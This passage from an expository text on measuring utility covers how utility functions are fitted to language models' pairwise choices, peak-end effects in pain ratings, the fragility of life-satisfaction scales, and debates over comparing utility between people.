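The agreement needs adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. If pepperoni is offered 80 per cent of the time, David's average falls from 2.6 to 2.2 when both drop their vetoes. But they can let a random draw decide, before any offers arrive, whether David has to drop his. If he has a one in four chance of having to do so, his average rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and John's rises from 1.2 to 1.4. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that groups of this kind have a reason to become utility maximisers.

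They present the argument as a sketch and list several gaps in it. For example, it assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. It also assumes that people can make such agreements and keep them, which the British evidence gives some reason to doubt. If couples had agreed on permanent weights, a transfer from husbands to wives shouldn't have changed what the couples bought.

The argument applies less clearly to one person with incomplete preferences. If the nurse's two utility functions were David's and John's, she would have good reason to plan to accept both swaps, since the plan scores higher on each function. Anyone who watched her carry it out could fit a single utility function to her choices, even though she still wouldn't rank anchovy against either of the others.

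### Fitting utilities to a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn how to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to act as helpful assistants. The models can write in the voice of almost anyone, so some researchers regard each one as a crowd of possible characters. This view raises the same problem as a household or a committee.

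Three claims about an AI system are easily confused: that a utility function fits its choices, that the function predicts what it does in other settings, and that the system wants anything. A function that fits its answers to one kind of question might not predict anything else it does. Even if the function predicts much of its behaviour, the system might not want anything.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers asked each question ten times in most experiments. They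 also swapped the order of the outcomes.

They used a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ². The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*)/√(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)).

If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and the noise in each has a variance of 0.5, the system chooses the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. If each variance is 2, this falls to 69 per cent.

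The fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had firmer preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a system chose at random and then stuck to its choices. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which is the value expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

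Some of this depends on how Mazeika and colleagues treated doubtful cases. When a model had no firm preference between two outcomes, it sometimes gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o, for example, tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. They therefore averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and found that the utilities then predicted new choices better. This is reasonable, but it can't distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, because the models had no "cannot compare" answer like the one Deparis and colleagues offered.

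Their most striking results are exchange rates between lives. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

*U*(*N*) = *a* log *N* + *b*

to the utility of saving *N* lives there, and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, although the same model may deny favouring any country if someone asks it directly.

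A ratio of ten to one can reflect either a strong bias between countries or a weak response to numbers. If the curves for two countries rise equally steeply, the ratio means that changing the country matters as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. A system that chose Japanese lives over the same number of American ones only 59 per cent of the time would have this exchange rate if it also chose ten lives over one in the same country only 59 per cent of the time. Readers need the slope of the curves as well as the ratio to tell whether the bias is strong.

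Zhou and Ackerman repeated the basic measurement on seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They used outcomes about religions, animals, countries and political policies, and fitted separate utilities for each group. The utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, and never fewer than 89 per cent. The outcomes about religions, animals and countries included a number of lives saved, so picking the larger number might have predicted many of the answers. But the utilities still predicted 92 per cent of choices about policies, which had no such numbers. This makes it fairly clear that a utility function fits most answers to this kind of question.

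### Making an outcome better

In a stricter test, a system that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied this test to 16 versions of recent language models, counting a model as two versions if it was tested with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger forms of each. For example, if the original outcome allowed people to practise their religion at home, a stronger form might allow them to do so in public. After people and another language model had checked these ladders of seven statements, 100 ladders remained.

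The researchers compared every statement with the same 30 other outcomes, twenty times each. A system with consistent preferences should choose a better statement over a given outcome at least as often as it chooses a worse one from the same ladder. On average, this held along the whole ladder for only 59.5 per cent of the pairings of a ladder with an outcome. Yet when the systems compared two statements from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. So they often preferred one statement to another, but chose it less often than the other when each was compared with some third outcome.

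Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these systems are. Their average score is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks, because a sequence fails if even one of its six steps goes the wrong way. An independent chance of about 8 per cent at each step would produce that score. Most sequences also showed a clear upward trend. The results count against a utility function that fits every choice, but we might expect them from one that fits more than 90 per cent of choices with some noise.

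A system that ignores the improvements also passes the test. If it always picks the other outcome, its sequence is flat and has no reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its sequences were unusually flat, and only 58 per cent of them showed a statistically significant trend.

The study does not support the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest of three related OpenAI models scored 25 per cent, the middle one 54 and the largest 41. With reasoning, the scores were 58, 74 and 59, so turning on reasoning raised scores more than choosing a larger model did. Three models are too few to refute Mazeika and colleagues, who compared many more, and developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Coherence was highest for questions about life and species and lowest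 for those about religion and personal freedom, where the people whose writing is in the training data disagree most.

### Changing the question

Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether details that ought not to matter affected the reading. Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar test on two models by translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them, adding spelling mistakes and replacing the letters A and B with other labels. The resulting utilities were highly correlated with the originals. But the outcomes range from a free kayak to an asteroid strike, with many large gaps in utility between them, so the correlation over the whole list can be high even if changes in wording reverse the order of outcomes with similar utilities.

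A 2025 study by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found less stability. Measures of how well a model's answers match those of different cultures were highly unstable when the format or phrasing of the questions changed (cited in Jee and Shaw, 2026, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*).

Jee and Shaw asked eight models to choose between films, with 20,000 comparisons for each model. All eight tended to pick critically acclaimed films that had done poorly at the box office over hits that critics had ignored. GPT-5.4 did so 88 per cent of the time and its smallest version 70 per cent. When the researchers asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, instead of which it preferred, they got a different ranking.

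That may still be coherent, since a film critic might love a slow Hungarian drama and recommend a comedy to her neighbours. But it makes the ranking less useful, because people are more likely to ask a chatbot for a recommendation than for its favourite film.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities predict answers to open questions. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston, and checked whether it named the painting with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities also predict answers in a different format, though the model is still answering a question about what it would choose.

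Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They asked each of seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version of the task, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not told what the sponsor had offered, then judged which of the two entries was better.

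In 8,400 such comparisons, leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. It didn't win more often when the difference in utility was larger. Offering a preferred outcome also produced no better work than offering nothing, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives.

To check whether the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it, the researchers kept the prize the same and added a plain instruction to try hard because the competition was important. Entries with this instruction won 76.8 per cent of the time. On average, it made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent.

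The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, since no real money was at stake. But they did respond to what the sponsor would fund, at least in extreme cases. After the researchers removed outright refusals, entries written to win funding for a harmful cause beat entries with no cause attached only 40.5 per cent of the time. The models may have learned during training to avoid helping with harmful projects, regardless of the preferences they stated when asked.

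Zhou and Ackerman infer that the measured preferences don't act as incentives. That seems right for these tasks, but the preferences may still influence other behaviour. A conscientious translator may care a great deal about which charity her employer supports and still translate equally well whichever it is. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which charities they advised people to donate to and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The fitted utilities therefore seem to predict behaviour that resembles choosing, but are little help in predicting effort. These results don't settle how the newest systems behave when they work for hours on their own, which Zhou and Ackerman didn't test.

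### Whether the system wants anything

Mazeika and colleagues' own work gives a reason for caution about what models want. They instructed a language model to answer as various American politicians and computed utilities for each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same system can therefore produce quite different utilities depending on whom it is imitating, and it can hardly want what all of them want. Counting only the answers a model gives as itself wouldn't settle what the system wants, because the default assistant is also a character that developers trained it to play. Even if a utility function fits that character's answers well, this doesn't show that the character's preferences belong to the system in a way that the others' don't.

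Mazeika and colleagues could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processed a description of the outcome, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. As with the neurons that tracked the value of juice, this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter the activity, as Ballesta and colleagues did with monkeys.

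What we mean by wanting also matters. If a preference is a disposition, as Guala thinks, a language model that reliably recommends one charity over another has a preference in a narrow sense, whatever goes on inside it. People usually mean more than this by wanting. We expect someone who wants her candidate to win to vote for him, argue for him and perhaps work late for him, and we infer her desire from the many different actions that serve the same end. Zhou and Ackerman looked for another action of this kind and didn't find it.

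They also suggest that the missing motivation is a reason to doubt that the models have good or bad experiences when they consider these outcomes. This inference is weaker. Effort and feeling often go together in humans, but we know that partly because people can tell us how they feel, and their bodies and brains resemble ours. A system that learned to write from human descriptions of feelings could report feelings it doesn't have, and a system that did have feelings might still have learned to work equally hard whatever the prize.

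## Happiness and life satisfaction reported as numbers

Governments, doctors and employers often ask people to report their feelings as a number. These answers are more direct evidence of experienced utility than choices are, because people don't always choose what feels best. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, give the extreme example of a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shocks, so every morning he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

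### Adding up moments

Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Researchers can measure it by asking people for a rating every minute, or by giving them a knob to slide as their feelings change. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) considers the day reconstruction method as an alternative when this is impractical. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each.

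To get from moments to the total utility of an episode, Kahneman and colleagues make three assumptions. Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged. Making a moment better never lowers the total. And replacing part of an episode with something that has a higher total makes the whole episode better, whatever comes before or after. They prove that these assumptions hold exactly when we can rank episodes by

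∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *u*(*t*) is the rating at time *t*, and *v* is a function that never falls as the rating rises and equals 0 for a neutral feeling. If *v* is a straight line, the total is the area under the curve of ratings, which is what Edgeworth wanted his hedonometer to record.

We need the function *v* because a pain rated 6 may not be twice as bad as a pain rated 3. We can find its shape by comparing durations. If two minutes at level 3 are as bad as one minute at level 5, then *v*(5) is twice *v*(3). The ratings have no fixed unit, so we use time as the unit, much as the standard gamble uses probability.

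On this account, the order of the moments doesn't matter. An evening that starts badly and ends well is worth as much as the same moments in reverse, as long as the ratings already reflect any dread or relief. Someone who wants her life to get better over time, not just contain more good moments, will reject the third assumption. Kahneman and colleagues offer the formula for cases where we have already decided to judge an outcome by how it feels, and they don't claim that experience is all that matters.

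### Colonoscopies and cold water

In one study, patients in a Toronto hospital rated their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Afterwards they rated the total amount of pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a lot in length, but length barely correlated with the later ratings (0.03). The average of the pain ratings at the worst moment and in the final moments correlated with them much more strongly (0.67). Kahneman and colleagues call this the peak-end rule.

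Suppose one patient rates their pain at 6 for ten minutes, after which it stops, while another rates it at 6 for ten minutes and then at 2 for five more. If ratings can be added up over time, the first patient suffers 60 units of pain and the second 70. But the average of the peak and final ratings is 6 for the first patient and 4 for the second, so the second will probably remember the procedure as less painful.

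A later experiment with 682 patients tested this directly. For a random half, the doctors left the tube in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure better than the others did.

People also act on such memories. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They also held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the two trials, 22 chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 people whose pain had clearly fallen during the extra 30 seconds and 5 of the other 11.

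They probably didn't think the extra pain was worth having. When people compare descriptions of a long trial and a short one side by side, they almost always pick the short one. In the experiment, participants seem to have compared their memories of the two trials and picked the less unpleasant one. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the claim that people's decisions maximise utility can be false, because we can test it against experienced utility. The evidence comes from short, passive episodes with no pleasant moments, so it may not apply to a holiday or a career.

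A less painful memory of a procedure can be worth some extra pain during it. The researchers wanted to know whether patients who remembered less pain would be more willing to return for another colonoscopy, which could save their lives. The formula can allow for this if it includes the moments after the procedure. But even a sincere rating given afterwards doesn't measure the sum of what someone felt.

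### Averaging answers from 0 to 10

Large surveys usually ask people something like "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10, rather than following them from minute to minute. People have to judge their life as a whole, and that judgement may differ from the sum of their feelings from moment to moment. Researchers average the answers to compare groups, and some governments use them to value policies.

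An average makes sense only under two conditions. First, the steps must be equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9. Suppose half the nurses on one ward answer 3 and half answer 9, while on another ward half answer 5 and half answer 6. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first ward seems more satisfied. But if each of the three steps between 6 and 9 is a third as large as the others, a 9 corresponds to 7 on a scale with equal steps. The first ward's average then falls to 5, so the second ward is more satisfied.

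Second, everyone must use the scale in the same way. If nurses on the first ward answer 7 when nurses on the second who feel the same would answer 8, the comparison is wrong even if the steps on the scale are equal.

Unequal steps also make it hard to study how happiness changes with income. If ratings rise more slowly among the rich, extra money may add less to their happiness, or the steps at the top of the scale may be larger. Benkert and colleagues use response times to test whether extra income adds less and less happiness, an idea they describe as commonly accepted but not yet established by evidence.

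### Bond and Lang's objection

Some surveys offer only three answers: "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". To compare groups, researchers usually assume that true happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that everyone has the same two cut-off points between answers. They then find the curves that best fit the answers.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
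| Group A | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| Group B | 21% | 55% | 24% |

If we put the cut-offs at 0 and 1.5, group A's answers fit a curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and group B's fit a curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, so group A seems happier on average.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, object that the fitted scale is only one of many that match the answers. Suppose true happiness is the exponential of the fitted scale. The cut-offs then become 1 and 4.48, and everyone still gives the same answer. If a group has mean μ and standard deviation σ on the fitted scale, its mean happiness is now e^(μ + σ²/2). This is e^1.125 = 3.08 for group A and e^1.3 = 3.67 for group B. B is now happier on average because the exponential stretches the top of the scale, where B has more people.

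A milder stretch can leave the ranking unchanged. If we halve the fitted scale before taking the exponential, the means are 1.70 for A and 1.69 for B. But if the two spreads differ at all, a strong enough stretch reverses the ranking. We stretch the top of the scale if the less happy group is more spread out, and the bottom if the happier group is.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research using transformations that they consider plausible. These results included the effects of marriage and disability, the U-shaped relationship between happiness and age, and comparisons between countries. Their tests also rejected the assumption that everyone has the same cut-offs, which affects both the first and second conditions.

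### Ratings and later actions

One way to check the ratings is to see whether they predict what people do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used annual surveys that followed the same people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they would move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital by the next.

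In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted these events better than a set of socioeconomic variables that included income, employment, education and family size. The margins were mostly small. Among German workers, the model with satisfaction explained 10.3 per cent of the variation in job changes, and the model with socioeconomic variables explained 9.0 per cent. For British workers, the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent. The socioeconomic variables were better at predicting house moves in Australia and hospital stays in Britain and Australia.

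In all three countries, people were less likely to leave when they were more satisfied, and in most cases the decline was nearly linear. Kaiser and Oswald infer that people can somehow apply a reliable numerical scale to their feelings.

Kaiser and Oswald's results are good evidence that higher numbers mean greater satisfaction. They support equal steps between the numbers only if the chance of leaving also falls in a straight line as true satisfaction rises, and nobody has an independent way to check that. Dalton made the same kind of objection to De Luc's mercury thermometer. In Britain, the line relating reported satisfaction to separating from a partner was visibly curved. If people rate partners and jobs in the same way, the chance of leaving can't fall in a straight line with true satisfaction in both cases. Kaiser and Oswald's main analysis also compares each person's answers across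 years, so it doesn't show that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

### How uneven the steps would have to be

Bond and Lang show that results can be reversed in principle. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025, revised 2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, ask how unequal people's steps would have to be for this to happen. They score a scale by how much its steps vary in size. The score is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole range. On a scale from 0 to 10, it is 0.2 if five of the steps are four times as large as the other five.

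Suppose people in groups A and B had answered on such a scale, with answers equally spaced from 0 at −1.5 on the fitted scale to 10 at 3.5. Taking the exponential would make the top step 90 times as large as the bottom one, for a score of 0.41. The mildest exponential stretch that reverses the ranking makes the top step 11 times as large as the bottom one and scores 0.24. Other shapes can reverse the ranking with a lower score. One that mainly shrinks the step from 3 to 4 and widens the step from 6 to 7 does so with a score of only 0.13 by Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula.

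To find out which scores are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in April 2026. Participants rated their satisfaction with life, then moved markers for the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Among those who passed the researchers' checks, about 36 per cent said they wanted equal steps, and the average score was 0.17 after correcting for low effort. The researchers also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then state it in ordinary units, which gave a score of 0.14.

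They then reran 1,610 regressions, containing 28,522 estimated effects, from 73 published papers on well-being. If any order-preserving distortion is allowed, about 60 per cent of the effects can change sign. With distortions of up to 0.2, about 25 per cent can. But almost none of the statistically significant effects that the papers' conclusions relied on can change sign within that limit. Results that were only just significant were more fragile, since about 85 per cent of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose their significance.

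Some effects can never change sign because the difference between two groups' averages is a weighted sum. Each step on the scale contributes the difference between the shares of the two groups that answer above it, multiplied by the size of the step. If one group has a larger share above every step, no change in the step sizes can give the other group the higher average. The two wards could swap places because the second had a larger share above the steps between 3 and 5, and the first had a larger share above those between 6 and 9.

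Ratings can establish that something such as unemployment is bad for life satisfaction, but they are a much less secure guide to how much extra income would make up for it. Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated this amount for unemployment using data on over 1.2 million Americans. If the steps on the rating scale are equal, someone on $54,000 a year would need about $226,000 more. If they are distorted by up to 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

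There is some reason to doubt the limit of 0.2. It comes partly from asking people how they used a scale, which is another self-report, and a scale on which half the steps are four times as large as the rest is not close to even. On the other hand, Kaiser and Lepinteur look for the smallest distortion that would reverse a result, even if nobody's scale has that shape, so their count of reversible effects may overstate how fragile the research is. They also set aside whether different people use the scale differently.

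### What fast answers reveal

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) use response times to learn how people who give the same answer differ. If a survey offers only "happy" and "unhappy", someone who feels wonderful should answer faster than someone who is barely happy.

Suppose the cut-off for groups A and B is at 0.5 on the fitted scale. About 84 per cent of A will answer "happy", compared with 62 per cent of B. But 4.5 per cent of B, and only 0.1 per cent of A, are more than two units above the cut-off. The fastest "happy" answers should therefore come mostly from B, and a researcher who saw this could infer that the ranking depends on how we stretch the scale.

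Liu and Netzer require that, at every moment after the question appears, the share of group A that has answered "happy" is at least as large as the share of group B, and the share that has answered "unhappy" is no larger. If this holds, the share of people above any given level of happiness is at least as large in A as in B, so no stretching of the happiness scale can give B the higher average.

An online survey of about 8,000 people tested the method. Each response time was compared with the time the same person took to state their marital status, to allow for people who are generally quick or slow. Follow-up questions confirmed that people with more extreme feelings had answered faster. Of 28 comparisons, 25 were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

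When a survey question had two possible answers, Liu and Netzer could rank the group averages in every comparison of satisfaction with work and social life, but only in some comparisons of happiness with life overall. When there were three possible answers, they couldn't rank the groups at all, because a person in the middle category moves closer to one cut-off as she moves away from the other. Their method therefore works best with two-answer questions, even though these seem to provide the least information.

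It still requires everyone to have the same cut-off. When the stricter condition fails and a researcher can rank only the averages, it also requires equally fast "happy" and "unhappy" answers to be equally far from the cut-off. This comparison could go wrong if people are quicker to admit to being happy than to being unhappy.

### Correcting for differences in scale use

To compare how people use scales, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same thing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, did this with about 3,350 online workers, using sliders from 0 to 100. Some of these calibration questions described an imaginary person's life, but people may imagine different details about that person. Others avoided this problem by being visual, such as asking how dark a circle was.

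Each participant's answers were roughly a shifted and stretched version of everyone else's. Suppose the average participant rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, while the nurse rates them 50, 60 and 70. Her answer is then 35 plus half the average answer, and we can reverse this formula to correct her ratings of her life. Her rating of 70 for life satisfaction would stay at 70, while her rating of 60 for freedom from anxiety would become 50.

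Differences in scale use can matter for some questions and not for others. Benjamin and colleagues found that groups tended to give similar answers to calibration questions with averages near 70 and different answers to those with averages near 55. Correcting for scale use barely changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several results for anxiety. It also made a large difference to estimates of inequality. When they removed random errors as well as differences in scale use, the variance in reported well-being fell by more than half.

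They tested the correction on questions with known answers. After the correction, people's slider ratings of their own height matched their actual height more closely.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to different kinds of question. Ratings of circles can't correct for the rest, such as a habit of modesty about one's own happiness. Their sample also wasn't representative. Two people who rate every circle the same might still feel differently when they both rate their happiness at 70, since nobody can show them the same feeling and ask them to rate it.

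Kahneman and colleagues are more optimistic about comparing feelings. An observer estimated the pain of 53 colonoscopy patients every minute during the procedure, and the patients gave their own ratings only afterwards. The peak and end of the observer's estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' ratings. This correlation would be surprising if each patient used the numbers in a completely different way.

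### Whether people choose what makes them happiest

Researchers use reported well-being to learn about preferences when they have no data on choices, as Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) note in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*. This works best if people choose what they expect to make them happiest.

In 2012 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people to imagine pairs of options, such as a better-paid job that left less time for sleep and a worse-paid one that left more. Participants said which option they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The two answers usually matched, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain choices after the researchers allowed for how happy people expected to be.

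The same group then studied a real decision, in which American medical students ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. Kaiser and Oswald note that these rankings were correlated with how happy the students expected to be. But the rankings and expected happiness implied substantially different trade-offs between features of the jobs, such as prestige. Expected life satisfaction matched the students' choices more closely than expected happiness did.

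People can also be wrong about what will make them happy. Kahneman and Sugden argue that people underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. If the nurse takes the hospital job and is less happy than she would have been at the clinic, she may have misjudged how she would feel, or she may have wanted harder work for its own sake. We can't tell which from her happiness ratings alone.

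### Weighing many aspects of well-being

If people care about more than happiness, surveys can ask about the other things too. In 2014 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot listed 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between imaginary changes to several of them at once. From these choices they estimated how much weight people gave each aspect, as the researcher did with the nurse's pay and hours. Aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and people's values received high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction.

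Multiplying a person's rating of each aspect by its weight and adding the results gives an index of her well-being. Unlike a happiness rating, this index uses people's own preferences to set how much each aspect counts relative to the others.

The index's weights come from hypothetical choices, in which people may claim to care more about their values than they do in practice. Aspects of well-being also overlap. For example, good health is valuable partly for the happiness it brings, so an index that includes both could count the same benefit twice.

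The weights don't correct for differences in how people use the scale either. If the nurse uses only half the range for every aspect, her estimated trade-offs will still be right, because her ratings of every aspect shrink by the same proportion. But if a colleague uses the whole range and a new rota benefits them both equally, the nurse's ratings will rise by half as much. A hospital that added up their gains using the same weights for everyone would count her benefit as half of her colleague's.

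## Comparing utility between people

Ann and Bob are nurses on the same ward, and their manager has to choose one of five rotas, *a* to *e*, for both of them. The manager has measured each nurse's utilities with standard gambles. Ann scores rota *a* at 1 and the others at 0. Bob scores *a* at 0.05, *b* at 1, *c* and *d* at 0.5, and *e* at 0. If the manager adds up the scores, *a* comes first with 1.05 and *b* second with 1.00.

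Since the unit of Bob's scale is a convention, she could multiply all his scores by ten without changing any of the choices they imply. But the totals would then be 1.5 for rota *a* and 10 for rota *b*. To decide which totals to use, she needs to know how much a unit on Bob's scale is worth in units of Ann's.

She doesn't need to know which of them is better off, because adding 100 to all of Bob's scores raises every total by 100 and leaves the order the same. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes comparisons of units, which a sum requires, from comparisons of levels, such as the claim that Bob is better off under *b* than Ann is under *a*. Someone who wants to help whoever is worst off needs to compare levels. A third kind of comparison uses a zero that means the same for everyone, such as a line between pleasure and pain. For the kinds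 of scale List considers, any one of these comparisons is enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

### Robbins's doubt

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins wrote that "[t]here is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". A person can look into their own mind but not into anyone else's. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons had explained that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, nobody could ever discover the difference. Both sides of every trade-off would matter more to that person by the same factor, so their choices would be the same as everyone else's.

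Robbins held that comparisons of utility between people are value judgements without scientific content, but he accepted that such judgements have an important role in economics, as Pivato (2010) notes in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*.

List agrees with Jevons that the evidence can't settle how strongly one person feels compared with another, but draws a different conclusion from this. Suppose researchers had complete records of Ann's and Bob's choices, facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity, and the records were identical. They would fit the obvious theory that Ann and Bob feel the same, but they would fit equally well with the theory that Bob feels everything a thousand times more strongly and shows it a thousand times less.

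List compares this with a translation problem posed by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist notices that people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either meaning fits everything the speakers do if the linguist adjusts her translations of other sentences. People still manage to translate because they rely on long-standing conventions about language.

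List thinks we can compare utilities in a similar way, by adding an assumption to the evidence, which doesn't determine the comparisons by itself. We might assume that certain states matter equally to everyone, for example by scoring starvation 0 and a full stomach 1 in every life. Or we might assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable, such as a pattern of brain activity. Either assumption would put Bob's and Ann's utilities on the same scale. However, a manager who made a different assumption might choose a different rota, and List's argument doesn't show which manager would be right.

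We may be able to infer more from the evidence than he allows. Scientists reject many theories that fit their data, because those theories posit differences that nothing explains. If Bob's brain resembles Ann's in every relevant way, it would be very strange if he felt a thousand times as much as she does. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, likewise suggest that similarities in people's anatomy and evolutionary history could be a natural basis for comparing their pleasures. This argument gives us good reason to dismiss a ratio of a thousand to one, but much less reason to dismiss a ratio of 1.2 to one, which would be enough to change the manager's decision. It also applies only to utility as a feeling, not to utility as an index of preferences.

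### Imagining being someone else

John Harsanyi, the economist who used gambles to defend utilitarianism, tried to derive comparisons between people from preferences themselves. In an example from Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Their rankings don't show whether Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish. But someone might rather be Makena, with her tastes, eating meat than Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Philosophers call this an extended preference. Nobody can become somebody else, but Greaves and Lederman point out that we can easily understand the claim that John would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus.

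Extended preferences about gambles would also give the manager a common unit. Suppose an observer has an equal chance of waking up as Ann or as Bob. If she is indifferent between rotas *a* and *b*, she must think that Ann's gain from *a* is as large as Bob's loss. If she prefers *b*, she thinks Bob's loss is larger. Harsanyi argued that this observer has the moral point of view because she doesn't know whose interests to favour. He also argued that she would choose the option with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls later imagined a similar choice and thought people would instead make the worst position as good as possible.

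The manager still has to find out whose extended preferences to use. Harsanyi thought that everyone ultimately has the same ones. He argued that Ann's and Bob's preferences differ only because of causes such as their genes and upbringing. If we include all these causes in the description of each life, nothing seems to be left to make Ann and Bob rank lives differently. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its object. When Ann considers a life that includes Bob's upbringing, his upbringing is part of what she is judging, but her own upbringing still affects how she judges it. A sociable person and a solitary one could both know everything about life as a librarian and still disagree about whether it is better than life as a publican.

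If observers disagree, someone has to combine their rankings, which leads back to a problem like Arrow's. Greaves and Lederman think any version of the theory also has one of three unwelcome results. It fails to respect people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a huge number of lives impossible to compare, or avoids both problems only by making the connection between preferences and what is good for people holistic and ungrounded, in a way they find deeply unattractive.

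Hausman (1995) raises a more basic objection in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Whether Ann is better off than Bob shouldn't depend on which of them a bystander would rather be. The bystander might want to be Bob because he is nobler, not because his life is better for him. If she wants to be Bob because she thinks he is better off, she needs some other reason for thinking so, and her preference adds nothing to that reason.

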